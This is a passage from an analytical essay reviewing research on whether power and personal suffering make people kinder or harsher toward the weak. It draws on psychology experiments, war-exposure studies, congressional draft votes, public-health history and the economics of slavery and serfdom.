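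Most experiments on power do not directly test how people treat those under their control. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's attitudes and behaviour towards others. In 279 of them, researchers induced or assigned power without also measuring it. Of those experiments, 163 specified how powerful the participant was but not how powerful the person they acted towards was, and only 98 included a powerful person dealing with a weak one. Hardly any studies examined how the powerful treat each other, so it is hard to tell whether power makes people colder towards the weak or towards everyone.

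Laboratory experiments on power probably make some people look kinder than they would be as rulers. An allocator who gets the role by chance has little reason to think he deserves it and no time to build up excuses. He must decide what the recipient gets, while a landlord can ignore a tenant's letter or leave it to an agent. Generosity costs the allocator a few euros and none of his authority. A ruler who makes a concession may also worry that his subjects will ask for more.

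Experiments on brief power could also make powerful people seem less kind than they are. A participant who recalls having power has no relationship with the stranger she is then asked to help, while a landlord may have known her tenant for years and come to feel responsible for him. Daily contact can link two people's welfare, but it can also accustom the powerful one to the other's suffering. A half-hour experiment is too short to measure either effect.

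Even the most powerful participants were subject to the experimenter, who set the rules and limits and paid them, whereas a ruler whom nobody can overrule decides how little his subjects get. Gordon and Puurtinen, for example, required proposers to give each responder at least 10 points, and about a third of the offers in the hard version were at or near that minimum.

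## Studies of people who have suffered themselves

A ruler with unchecked power may have been poor, bereaved or persecuted before gaining it. If misfortune teaches people to help others who suffer, as Virgil's Dido says, the weak would do better under rulers who have had hard lives.

The psychologists Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt call kindness of this sort *altruism born of suffering*. *Altruism Born of Suffering and Prosocial Behavior Following Adverse Life Events* (2009) contrasts this idea with the better-supported view that kindness grows out of good experiences, while violence often leads to more violence. It proposes that suffering can make people more motivated to help the disadvantaged, including members of other groups. It acknowledges that many of the studies it reviews can't establish whether people helped for the other person's sake. Suffering can also make people want revenge,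 sometimes even when nobody was to blame. After Hurricane Mitch, for example, researchers found thoughts of revenge among adolescents in Nicaragua.

People who have suffered may find it easier to imagine a need they once had, which is one reason to expect altruism from them. Batson and colleagues (1996), in *I've Been There, Too*, tested whether such people feel more empathy for someone who has the same need now. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reports that participants who had had acne when they were younger felt more empathy and compassion for an adolescent with acne than other participants did. In another study it cites, people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw someone abusing a child. Although this shows only what people expected of themselves, it is consistent with the acne finding.

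### How survivors judge people who fail

Ruttan and colleagues suspected that this sympathy depends on how well the sufferer is coping. They first tested the idea on 54 people in the Chicago area who had signed up for a polar plunge, an event where people enter icy water. Participants read about Pat, who badly wants to take part but can't stand waiting in the cold in his swimming trunks, and leaves. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the story either in a heated waiting room before their own plunge or within a week after it. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat (an average of 3.5 versus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more contempt (3.0 versus 1.9).

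The people in the waiting room were still expecting to face the cold. On Aristotle's account, that alone would make them pity Pat more, so the difference may come partly from their expectation rather than from what the others had been through. The water may also have been less unpleasant than it looked, in which case those who had plunged knew more about what Pat faced.

To test this second explanation, the researchers gave students a tiring test in which they memorised nine-digit numbers for twenty minutes. All 135 participants read about an employee who became too tired to finish the same test. One group read about him right after taking the test, while still tired, and another read about him a week later. A third group never took the test. If people were harsh only because they had learned that the test was manageable, both groups that had taken it should have been harsh.

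In the next study, researchers asked 227 Americans about a man who applies for many jobs without success and then starts selling drugs. Some participants were looking for work, some had looked in the past, and some had never been out of work.

| What participants rated | Never went through it | Going through it | Came through it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the employee who gave up (0–100) | 47 | 54 | 42 |
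| Willingness to rehire him (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Difficulty of overcoming unemployment (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

People who had come through the ordeal were the harshest in both studies, which counts against the idea that they just had better information. But Ruttan and colleagues compared them with the other two groups combined, and the more forgiving people still going through the ordeal raised the combined average. If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between people who had come through it and people who had never faced it could be due to chance in each study. The evidence is stronger that people in the middle of an ordeal are more forgiving than people who have come through it. This result is less certain for unemployment, since those who had found work may have had an easier search than those still looking.

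Better evidence about past suffering comes from a study of 323 people, some of whom had been bullied. Each person read one of three stories about a high school student. In the first, the student is being bullied and finally loses control, injuring the bullies and other students nearby. In the second, he keeps enduring the bullying. In the third, he commits the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling.

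Former victims of bullying felt less compassion than other participants did for the bullied student who turned violent (4.9 compared with 5.4). They thought better of the student who endured the bullying (5.5 compared with 5.1), and may have felt slightly more compassion for him too. They judged the grieving student, who had been just as violent, about the same as everyone else did, so a stronger dislike of violence can't explain why they were harder on the bullied student who turned violent. They seem to have been less tolerant of failure only when it came from a hardship they had overcome themselves.

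Ruttan and colleagues explain this partly by the *hot-cold empathy gap*, the tendency of people who are not hungry, frightened or in pain to underestimate how strongly those states affect behaviour. Dieters who aren't hungry underestimate how much hunger will influence what they eat. A divorced woman may remember that she was distraught, but she can't bring the feeling back at will. She also remembers that she coped, and people tend to think a task is easier once they have completed it, so she may wonder why a colleague going through a divorce can't cope as well. In the unemployment study, people who had once been out of work thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this belief accounted for some of their lower compassion.

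If this is right, Aristotle's remark that people feel pity when they remember similar misfortunes needs a qualification, because people can remember a misfortune without remembering how it felt. A landlord who once lost a basement flat to a flood may sympathise with a flooded tenant who mops the floor and pays on time, but be less patient than other landlords with one who falls behind on the rent, even though the second tenant needs her patience more. Also, most powerful people who once suffered came through it well, since people ruined by suffering seldom end up with power over anyone.

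Most people expect the opposite, that having endured a hardship makes someone more lenient toward others going through it. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent student more leniently, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never been bullied. Ninety-nine chose the first teacher, including 42 of the 45 who had themselves been bullied. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a survey of 400 Americans in which 80% thought that people who have had a similar experience understand another person's emotions more accurately. Someone seeking mercy may therefore turn to a person who has endured the same hardship when someone else would be more lenient.

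### Hard childhoods and later misfortunes

Other researchers have asked whether people who have suffered more are kinder in general, not just in how they judge a stranger in a story.

Suffering doesn't seem to make children kinder. *Prosocial Behavior in the Context of Childhood Interpersonal Trauma* (Coulombe, 2021) combined 24 studies of children who had experienced maltreatment, bullying or other violence. Children with more trauma were less prosocial, with a correlation of −.16 and a plausible range from −.23 to −.09. If trauma and prosocial behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 children in the more traumatised half are in the less prosocial half. Learning that a child was in the more traumatised half would then slightly lower the odds that the child was kind, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. The trauma may not be the cause, because children who are mistreated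 at home may also see few examples of kindness there.

The negative link was stronger for maltreatment than for other kinds of trauma. It was also stronger when teachers, other children or examiners rated the child's behaviour than when the child or a caregiver did. Self-reports may therefore make suffering look better for character than it is, and much of the evidence about adults comes from self-reports.

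Lim, Poulin and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs in predicting prosociality*, found more encouraging results among adults. In a survey of 359 Americans, people who had been through more misfortunes, such as a serious illness or a natural disaster, reported more concern for others and more altruistic acts, and were more likely to volunteer. Each additional misfortune was associated with 14% higher odds of having volunteered for 51 to 100 hours in the past year instead of not at all.

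In a second study, the researchers followed 1,157 Americans over several years. They first measured how benevolent participants thought other people were, using statements such as "Human nature is basically good." They then recorded new misfortunes and later helping. Misfortune predicted more volunteering and charitable involvement, but only among people who had thought well of others at the start. The researchers measured these beliefs first, so the later helping can't have caused them. The beliefs may still have reflected a kind character that participants already had.

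Lim and colleagues suggest that people who think others are good expect to be helped in return when they help. They also cite earlier research in which guilt explained much of the link between adversity and kindness, perhaps because people felt indebted to those who had supported them. If either explanation is right, suffering makes people kinder partly through reciprocity. It would then do less to make a powerful person kind to the weak if that person expects nothing back from them, or got through hard times without help.

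The same idea might explain why maltreated children seem to fare so differently. Their suffering comes from other people, often the people who should look after them, so they have little reason to think others are good. But this is a guess, and Lim and colleagues note that such beliefs are surprisingly stable even after adversity.

### War and loyalty to one's own side

Ten years ago, research on war seemed to support altruism born of suffering. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined 16 studies and concluded that people exposed to wartime violence tend to behave more cooperatively afterwards. Much of the evidence came from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and displaced nearly half the population. In a survey of more than 10,000 households three to five years after the war, people whose households had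 suffered death, injury or displacement were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than people from other households.

This cooperation had limits. Eight years after the war, researchers asked people in the north-west of the country to divide rewards with an anonymous partner. Direct victims of the violence were less selfish than other people by 23 percentage points when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. Young street footballers who had lived through heavier violence were more generous towards their teammates but not towards their opponents, and they got more yellow and red cards.

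It is also hard to tell whether the war caused the cooperation. Armed groups may have targeted leading families, who already took a larger part in village life, and the least cooperative people may have left and never returned. Bauer and colleagues describe several attempts to address this problem, such as comparing people within the same village, but accept that none fully solves it. They also note that violence seems to have made neighbours less cooperative in one case. In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set people in the same community against each other, those with more exposure to violence trusted others from their village less.

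In *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, Barceló (2025) reanalysed a much larger body of evidence, the original data from 172 studies covering more than 50 countries. He also separately examined the studies whose designs give better evidence about causes. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome of exposure to wartime violence | All studies | Stronger designs only |
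|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.05 (could be chance) | below zero (could be chance) |
| Taking part in social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Antagonism towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Seeing former enemies as a threat | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identifying with one's own side | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Voting for one's own side | 0.12 | 0.13 |

All these effects are small, but hostility to former enemies and loyalty to one's own side are much more consistent than any gain in altruism. The increase in group participation was no longer statistically significant once Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The increase was also larger when people reported their own exposure than when researchers used other records, so faulty memory may explain some of it.

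The hostility seems to be aimed mainly at former enemies. Barceló found no consistent effect on authoritarian attitudes or on intolerance towards groups such as immigrants. The hostility also showed little sign of fading. If rulers react as other people do, their suffering in a war should make little difference to how they treat a weak group that had no part in it, but a weak group that was on the other side has reason to fear worse treatment.

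### The Turkish deployment lottery

Between 1984 and 2011, the Turkish army drafted nearly every young man in the country. Among men in the same branch and military occupation, a lottery decided where each one served. About a quarter of all draftees, nearly 3.5 million, went to areas where the army was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish insurgent group. The lottery came close to assigning men to war at random, which researchers could not ethically do themselves.

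Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, surveyed 5,024 of these men in 2019, all living outside the conflict area. They measured each man's exposure by the number of fighters killed in his district while he served there. Men from the most violent postings were no more active in community or political life than men who had served where there was no fighting, but they scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of animosity, which included views such as opposing a peaceful settlement and not wanting neighbours from an ethnic minority. If these attitudes follow a bell curve, the typical man from a violent posting was more hostile than about 62% of those from peaceful ones. The effects largely persisted among men who had left the army at least twenty years earlier.

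In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler used real money to test whether these attitudes affected how the men treated people in need. They offered 1,283 of the veterans 2,500 lira each, a little more than a month's minimum wage, and asked how much of it they would give to a poor family. They asked some about a family in Amasya, a province where almost everyone is ethnically Turkish, and others about a family in Hakkari, a mostly Kurdish province at the center of the conflict region. The researchers carried out the decisions of only two men, chosen at random, but each man knew that his might be one of them.

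Compared with men who had served in peaceful places, veterans who had seen combat gave 217 lira more to the family in Amasya and 226 lira less to the family in Hakkari. The average gift was 1,635 lira. Men who had served in the conflict zone without seeing combat did not show this pattern. The lottery determined where a man served but not whether he saw combat, so some other difference between the men may have contributed, though the groups had similar backgrounds before their service.

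The family in Hakkari lived in the middle of the war the combat veterans had fought in. The veterans gave the family less than men who had never been near the fighting did, apparently because they associated the family with the enemy. On Dido's view, the veterans should have been especially ready to help. In the wider survey, men who had served in the conflict zone were more likely to say that Kurdish identity felt distant from their own, and they scored higher on some measures of aggression and authoritarianism.

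Kibris and colleagues think that earlier studies found more cooperation because people in war-damaged places need their neighbours for safety and scarce goods, whereas the Turkish veterans went home to peaceful towns. This plausibly explains the results from Sierra Leone, and it suggests that much of the cooperation there came from mutual need. But their claim that exposure to war does not in itself promote altruism goes further than their results allow, since combat veterans were more generous to the Turkish family.

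Besides suffering, the conscripts had military training, carried weapons and fought, and any of this could have made them hostile to Kurds. The lottery can show how serving in a war affects men, but it can't separate the effect of being shot at from the effect of learning to see the other side as enemies. Civilian victims may respond differently.

These men's loyalty to their own side did not always protect their partners. Cesur and Kibris used the same lottery in *Subjecting the Average Joe to War Theatre Triggers Intimate Partner Violence* and found that exposure to the conflict led to later violence against them.

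### Refugees and their descendants

Some people respond to past suffering much as Staub and Vollhardt hoped. Barceló cites research finding that victims of wartime violence were more supportive of refugees. Bauer and colleagues list an earlier version of that research, which measured Liberians' willingness to host refugees ten years after their own civil war. Barceló also cites studies from Greece and the United States in which the descendants of displaced people were similarly open to outsiders.

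These findings are compatible with the hostility that Barceló found elsewhere if the refugees had nothing to do with the violence their hosts or their hosts' families had suffered, since people can be kind to strangers in need and still hate an old enemy. The problem that Ruttan and colleagues identified may also not apply to the descendants. They know about the flight from family stories and did not live through it, so they have no success of their own to hold against a refugee who is struggling. If that is the reason for their sympathy, a ruler whose family suffered could be kinder to the weak than one who personally overcame suffering.

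In a study from Israel that Barceló cites, however, having relatives who had been victims made little difference to people's attitudes towards other groups. Welcoming refugees is also a limited test of how people use power, because a once-oppressed group that now rules others may have to give up land or authority to treat them well.

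## Natural experiments on rulers who share a danger with the ruled

If people are more forgiving during an ordeal than after it, rulers might treat their subjects better while both face the same danger. Researchers can't put legislators in danger to test this, but wars and epidemics have threatened some politicians more than others.

### Votes on the draft

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, compared how members of the US Congress voted on conscription when they had draft-age sons and when they had draft-age daughters. McGuirk and colleagues recount that in April 1917, Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment to make members of Congress subject to the draft too. Frank Clark of Florida agreed that it would be cowardly to send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt." The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86, so most members were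 exposed to the danger only through their families.

Parents don't choose a child's sex, so legislators with a 20-year-old son should differ only by chance from those with a 20-year-old daughter in party, constituency and beliefs. But the army could draft only the sons. Among legislators with the same number of sons and the same number of daughters, McGuirk and colleagues compared those who had a son of draft age with those who had only a daughter of that age. The two groups did not differ significantly in party, age, income or time in office.

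The researchers gathered votes from 1917 to 1974, a period that includes both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. They could tell which side favoured the draft in 140 roll-call votes, often from newspaper reports published the week of the debate. These votes involved 2,287 legislators, who had 5,737 children.

On average, legislators supported conscription 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered that support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point increase. Legislators with draft-age sons voted like everyone else on matters unrelated to the draft, so they had not simply become less warlike.

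They were responding to a fairly small risk. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of the men who registered for the draft in these wars died in battle, though service could also damage a man's health and career. Influential families could reduce the risk further, and the researchers cite an estimate that only about a quarter of eligible men from privileged groups served during the Vietnam War. Still, Edward Pou, a congressman from North Carolina, lost a son in France in the First World War.

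Sons and daughters might affect their parents' politics for reasons other than the draft, so the researchers also looked at the draft's upper age limit. They used a *regression-discontinuity* design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, where little else should differ. Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher if the son was just over the limit than if he was just under it. As a placebo test, the researchers made the same comparison for legislators' only daughters, whom the army could not draft at any age, and the difference was less than half a point.

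This gap may be larger than the first because some legislators with draft-age daughters had sons-in-law in danger, which would make the two groups in the first comparison more alike. Legislators with only one son may also have been especially anxious about losing him.

Knowing that a legislator had a draft-age son still helps little in predicting how they would vote. In the raw figures, legislators with draft-age sons supported conscription in 56% of votes, and those with only draft-age daughters did so in 63%. But small differences can decide close votes. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had had a son at risk of being drafted, supporters of conscription would have lost 30 of the 88 votes they won. One of these was a 1970 Senate vote on an amendment that would in effect have ended the draft.

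### When the son grew too old

Support for conscription recovered once legislators' sons were too old to be drafted. Legislators were 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for it a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before, relative to legislators whose youngest daughter passed the same age. The estimate for that year could be due to chance, but the increase was about as large three years after the son passed the limit and stayed positive in later years.

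McGuirk and colleagues asked whether legislators whose sons could be drafted were only protecting them or had learned something about the draft. A congressman with a son at risk might study the draft more closely, discover what it did to other families and oppose it for their sake. He would still know this after his son became too old to be drafted, so his opposition should have continued, or at least faded slowly. The researchers conclude instead that legislators acted out of self-interest. That term is a little harsh, since many of them were presumably acting for their sons' good, but they showed little sign of a lasting concern for other people's sons.

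The timing doesn't rule out a short-lived concern for other men's sons. On Aristotle's account, a father pities them while he expects the same harm to reach his own son, so his pity would also end when his son became too old to fight. A legislator's vote against the draft protected all the sons, including his own, so it can't distinguish this pity from a wish to save his own son. Votes on exemptions might separate the motives, because an exemption could keep a legislator's son at home while someone else's went in his place. But the researchers left out votes whose direction was unclear, such as those on exemptions for certain groups. Neither motive would protect the young men liable to the draft for long after the legislators' own sons were safe.

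Voting against conscription is also an imperfect measure of treating the public well. One argument for the draft in 1917 was that citizens were equally obliged to defend a democracy. The draft seems to have been popular at the time, and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. By the Cold War the draft had become unpopular and this electoral disadvantage had disappeared. So the shared danger made legislators more protective of young men like their sons, whether or not that was what voters wanted.

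### Whether daughters teach their parents anything

A daughter could change a legislator's views by teaching him about problems he will never face himself, and that knowledge should last longer than fear for a son. *Female Socialization* (Washington 2008) found that among members of Congress with the same number of children, each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* reports members' ratings from the National Organization for Women, on a scale of 0 to 100. Among members with two children, those with one daughter scored nine points higher than those with two sons, and those with two daughters scored another 18 points higher.

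In *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, Glynn and Sen (2015) reported a similar pattern among 224 judges on the US Courts of Appeals. They collected 990 cases from 1996 to 2002 about women's rights, mostly claims of discrimination at work. Judges with at least one daughter took the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often than judges who had the same number of children but no daughters.

Glynn and Sen then compared several explanations. Judges with daughters were no tougher on men convicted of rape and sexual assault, which counts against the idea that they wanted to protect their daughters. A second or third daughter didn't increase the effect, which counts against the idea that daughters lobbied their fathers. The pattern was clearer among male judges, which fits the idea that daughters taught them things female judges already knew. That would be a gain in cognitive empathy without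 any shared danger. But the comparison included only 26 women, so it is weak evidence for learning over the other explanation Glynn and Sen take seriously, that parents benefit when the law protects their daughters' jobs.

Later research casts doubt on whether the daughter effect exists. *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Mia Costa and colleagues that found little sign of it in the Congresses after those Washington studied. Costa and colleagues suggested that growing hostility between the parties had left members less room to vote on their personal views. If so, daughters should have made more difference in the 1980s, when the parties were less divided.

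Green and colleagues tested this in 20 Congresses, starting in 1981. In the four Congresses that Washington had studied, each daughter raised a member's score on women's issues by 5.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They found almost no effect in the 1980s, and the average across all 20 Congresses was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. By comparison, Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points in Washington's period.

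Washington's analysis was sound, and Green and colleagues reproduced her result with newly collected data. But only the members who served in the years she studied showed the pattern, and they showed it throughout their careers. She seems to have studied an unusual group of legislators by chance. These re-tests did not cover judges, so Glynn and Sen may still be right, but their finding now looks less secure.

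Green and colleagues warn that researchers can look for effects of children's sex in many countries and periods, and that striking results get attention while the rest go unnoticed. The same warning applies to the study of draft-age sons. Its result is less likely to come from an unusual group of legislators, though, because it covers four wars and follows the same people as their sons grow too old for the draft. It also concerns votes that could directly affect a legislator's child, whereas few votes on women's issues would make an immediate difference to a particular congressman's daughter. But the study covers only one country's legislature, and the result would be more convincing if it also held in another.

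### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Conscription may have led governments to tax the rich more heavily. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass mobilisation for war created demands for higher taxes on the wealthy, to spread the burden of war more fairly. People argued that a state that conscripted poor men's labour should also conscript rich men's money. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), their study of two centuries of inheritance taxes, found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes, but little evidence that extending the vote did.

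This argument about equal sacrifice starts from the complaint that the danger is not equally shared, and it doesn't require the rich to feel anything for the poor. A government fighting a mass war also needs millions of ordinary people to serve and work, and they could refuse. Mutual vulnerability may therefore explain the higher taxes better than shared exposure does.

The danger that war posed to the rich seems to have made them less willing to pay taxes. According to Dorr and Shin's *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020), the rich wanted lower taxes because they expected war to destroy part of their wealth. Using data from up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin argue that mass warfare raised the tax burden on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

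These studies don't settle why taxes rose. Tchaouchev (2025) points out in *The Costs of War* that comparisons of tax rates between countries don't show whether conscripts and their families were the ones demanding the change. Supporters of progressive taxation later found themselves on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded, according to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of a later book by Scheve and Stasavage.

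### Epidemics and public health

Infectious disease is harder for the powerful to avoid than military service. In Prussia in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rich and poor did not live in fully separate areas, so diseases spread between them. The voting rules gave the wealthy most of the power over public spending. Krieger (2023), in *Elites and health infrastructure improvements in industrializing regimes*, used records on more than 5,000 politicians to study when they spent money on the health of the poor.

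Krieger distinguished measures that stop diseases from spreading, such as sewers and water pipes, from measures that help people get medical care, such as public hospitals. Counties provided more of both where industrialists and other wealthy people without large estates had more political power relative to landowners. This held for preventive measures whether the local workers' movement was strong or weak, but for medical care only where workers were well organised.

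The likely reason is that a rich Prussian could pay a doctor to treat him at home but could not build his own sewer system. He shared his workers' danger of infection, but not their danger of going untreated. Two votes in the German parliament fit this explanation. In an 1883 vote on who would be eligible for compulsory health insurance, support for the reform was related to the strength of the Social Democrats, the workers' party. Krieger found no such relationship in a 1900 vote on inspecting meat for a parasitic worm that anyone could catch from raw pork.

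Besides fear of illness, profit was a reason to build sewers. An epidemic could stop production in a factory, and landlords could charge more for houses with running water. Krieger groups health and profit together as motives that don't depend on pressure from below, so his comparison can't show how much each mattered.

Evidence from an earlier epidemic suggests that profit mattered a good deal. In *Private Interest in the Public Good*, Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner (2026) studied the cholera outbreak of 1866, which armies helped spread during the Austro-Prussian War. Troop movements had little to do with a city's plans for its water supply, so they offer something close to a natural experiment. The epidemic raised a city's chance of building modern waterworks in a given year by about 35%, but from a base of only about 1%, so most cities hit by cholera still waited years for clean water.

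Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner found that the pressure for reform came from elites outside agriculture, who employed skilled workers, used expensive equipment and wanted to avoid another sudden loss of labour. If fear of catching cholera had been the main motive, landowners should have pushed for clean water too, unless they felt safe on their estates. The industrialists depended on their workers for profit, so they had a reason to keep them alive but much less reason to help people too old or sick to work. Those people benefited from clean water mainly because a city can't easily supply it to skilled workers alone.

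British towns had similar reasons to act, but many delayed. Although Parliament required them in the 1870s to provide sanitation and offered them cheap loans, *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* reports that many were still spending little on public works in the mid-1880s. Investment grew rapidly only after 1890, and the study identifies changes in borrowing costs as a powerful influence. The risk of infection to wealthy townspeople throughout those years was evidently not enough to make their towns pay for sanitation sooner.

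## The historical record of dominant human groups

Slaveholders and feudal landlords had far more power over others than councillors deciding whether to pay for a sewer, and they often kept it for centuries. Their history includes both massacres and reforms, so people can find examples to support almost any view of how such groups behave. Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, warns researchers against searching the past only for cases that fit their theory.

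One safeguard is to choose cases in which dominant groups had different things at stake. American slaveholders had nearly complete power over other people and wrote down their reasons for using it. After the Black Death, landlords in western and eastern Europe both ran short of workers, but their peasants ended up with very different rights. Elites in many countries gave up some of their power by extending the vote. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) identifies Britain's campaign against the slave trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, which makes it a good place to look for benevolence. Liberia's rulers came from a people who had themselves escaped oppression.

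In each case it helps to ask what the dominant group knew about the suffering of the weak, what it feared from them, and what it gained by ruling them. Extreme cases can reveal motives and what is possible, but not how often powerful groups are kind.

### What slaveholders knew

Thomas Jefferson used enslaved boys to make nails in a workshop at Monticello, his Virginia plantation. In 1803, while Jefferson was president, one of the boys, Cary, badly injured another, Brown. Jefferson wrote to his son-in-law that if Brown recovered and the law did not punish Cary, he would have to make an example of him "in terrorem to others", meaning to frighten them. He wanted to sell Cary to a trader from Georgia, or to anyone far enough away that the boys would never hear of him again. He wrote that to them it would be "as if he were put out of the way by death", and that he cared little about the price.

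Jefferson was responding to a violent attack, and an employer of free workers would probably have punished Cary too. But Jefferson's plan was aimed at the other boys. It depended on knowing that they would dread such a separation, so he was using cognitive empathy to control them. He also knew what bereavement was like, since he had buried his wife and four of their six children.

In 1829, the Supreme Court of North Carolina set out the reasoning behind this kind of control in a ruling that NCpedia's *State v. John Mann* calls probably the most notorious opinion on slavery by any American state court. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman, Lydia, from her owner, and he shot and wounded her when she fled a punishment. A jury convicted him of battery, but the court overturned the verdict. Justice Thomas Ruffin wrote that the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the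 slave perfect."

Ruffin assumed that enslaved people have wills of their own. He reasoned that nobody would willingly labour for life for someone else's comfort, and concluded that only unlimited authority over the body could make enslaved people obey. He added that he felt the harshness of this "as deeply as any man can", and described a struggle between "the feelings of the man, and the duty of the magistrate." Ruffin owned slaves, so his distress may have been partly for show. If it was sincere, he felt compassion for Lydia and still ruled that the law could not punish the man who shot her.

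North Carolina's judges were less willing to let masters kill. In *State v. Boon* (1801), one judge defined murder as the unlawful killing of "a reasonable being" and held that killing a slave could meet the definition. In *State v. Reed* (1823), another called absolute power over a slave's life abhorrent to anyone who had felt the influence of Christianity. Ten years after the Mann case, Ruffin himself ruled that masters must not kill their slaves, according to Kodama's Japanese study of his opinions. So the courts that let masters hurt enslaved people still recognised them as human beings who could be murdered.

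When slaveholders learned that the people they ruled could harm them, fear made them harsher, and they tried to make such harm more difficult. In 1831 Nat Turner led a rebellion in Virginia in which enslaved people killed more than fifty white people. According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, more enslavers then agreed that white people's power over enslaved Black people had to be absolute. Turner had been a preacher, and Virginia's legislature banned Black people from preaching.

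### The economics of forced labour

Slaveholders also had a great deal to gain. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarises the economist Evsey Domar's 1970 hypothesis that landowners force people to work when workers are scarce and land is plentiful. Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. A landlord who wants to hire him must offer about 100 sacks, leaving nothing for himself. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landlord can take up to 60 sacks.

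In a crowded country, one more worker might add only 45 sacks to the harvest, and competition for jobs would push his pay down to about that level. The landlord would gain only 5 sacks by tying him to the land. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together, though any two can. He also thought landlords needed a government willing to take their side.

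Being needed by the strong does not always make the weak safer. In a repeated game, the weaker party can stop cooperating if the stronger one exploits it. A serf's labour is valuable too, but if he has no right to leave and his lord can beat him for refusing to work, his value gives the lord a reason to keep him from leaving.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models a worker who accepts an employer's terms if they are worth at least *u* − *g* to him, where *u* is what he could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can threaten if he refuses. If *u* is 50 and *g* is 30, he will accept terms worth only 20. If nothing could hurt him, *g* would be zero and the employer would have to offer terms worth at least 50. The threat works because the worker can suffer, and the employer's own capacity to suffer plays no part in the model.

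In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labour scarcity has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing extra effort out of them. It also improves workers' other options, which discourages coercion. Scarcity increases coercion overall only if its effect on prices is larger than its effect on those options. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that employers who must pay for guards and weapons before they find workers will spend less on them when workers are hard to find.

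The model also implies that markets in slaves make enslaved people worse off, presumably because the owners who can get the most out of them will pay the highest price. Coercion is less practical in work that requires skills useful only to one employer, because a worker has little reason to learn them if his master will take whatever he earns from them.

The Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350, created a shortage of labour. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but peasants left for better terms, and by about 1500 serfdom had largely disappeared there. In much of eastern Europe, landlords gradually tightened their control over peasants during the following centuries. Rich and poor had both been exposed to the plague, although it may have been milder in parts of the east. Landlords in both regions still tried to keep labour cheap.

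Historians have long argued about why serfdom declined in western Europe but intensified in the east, according to VoxEU. Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that peasants gained freedom because they could move to vacant farms or find work in towns. Robert Brenner replied that a labour shortage couldn't explain why serfdom declined in some societies and intensified in others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model offers a way to reconcile these views. Western peasants had more towns to flee to, while eastern landlords later profited from exporting grain and had rulers' help in catching runaways. Brenner was probably right that politics mattered, but scarcity still gave peasants options, and politics determined whether they could use them.

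In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's theory with records of 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Landlords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar predicted, though the effect weakened as land per worker rose. All these villages were in one society where the law already favoured landlords, so the result supports Domar's account of what landlords do when peasants can't easily leave, but is weaker evidence about why western peasants became free.

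### Widening the vote

Elites sometimes give up power without losing a war or a revolution. At the start of the nineteenth century, small groups of propertied men controlled most European parliaments. By 1938 most European countries had at some point given the vote to nearly all men, and many had given it to women too.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. In their account, the poor can threaten to revolt only occasionally, for example when a government is weak. The elite could promise them cheaper bread, but everyone knows it could break that promise once the crowds had gone home. The vote is harder to take back, so extending it makes the promise believable and protects the poor even after they can no longer threaten to revolt.

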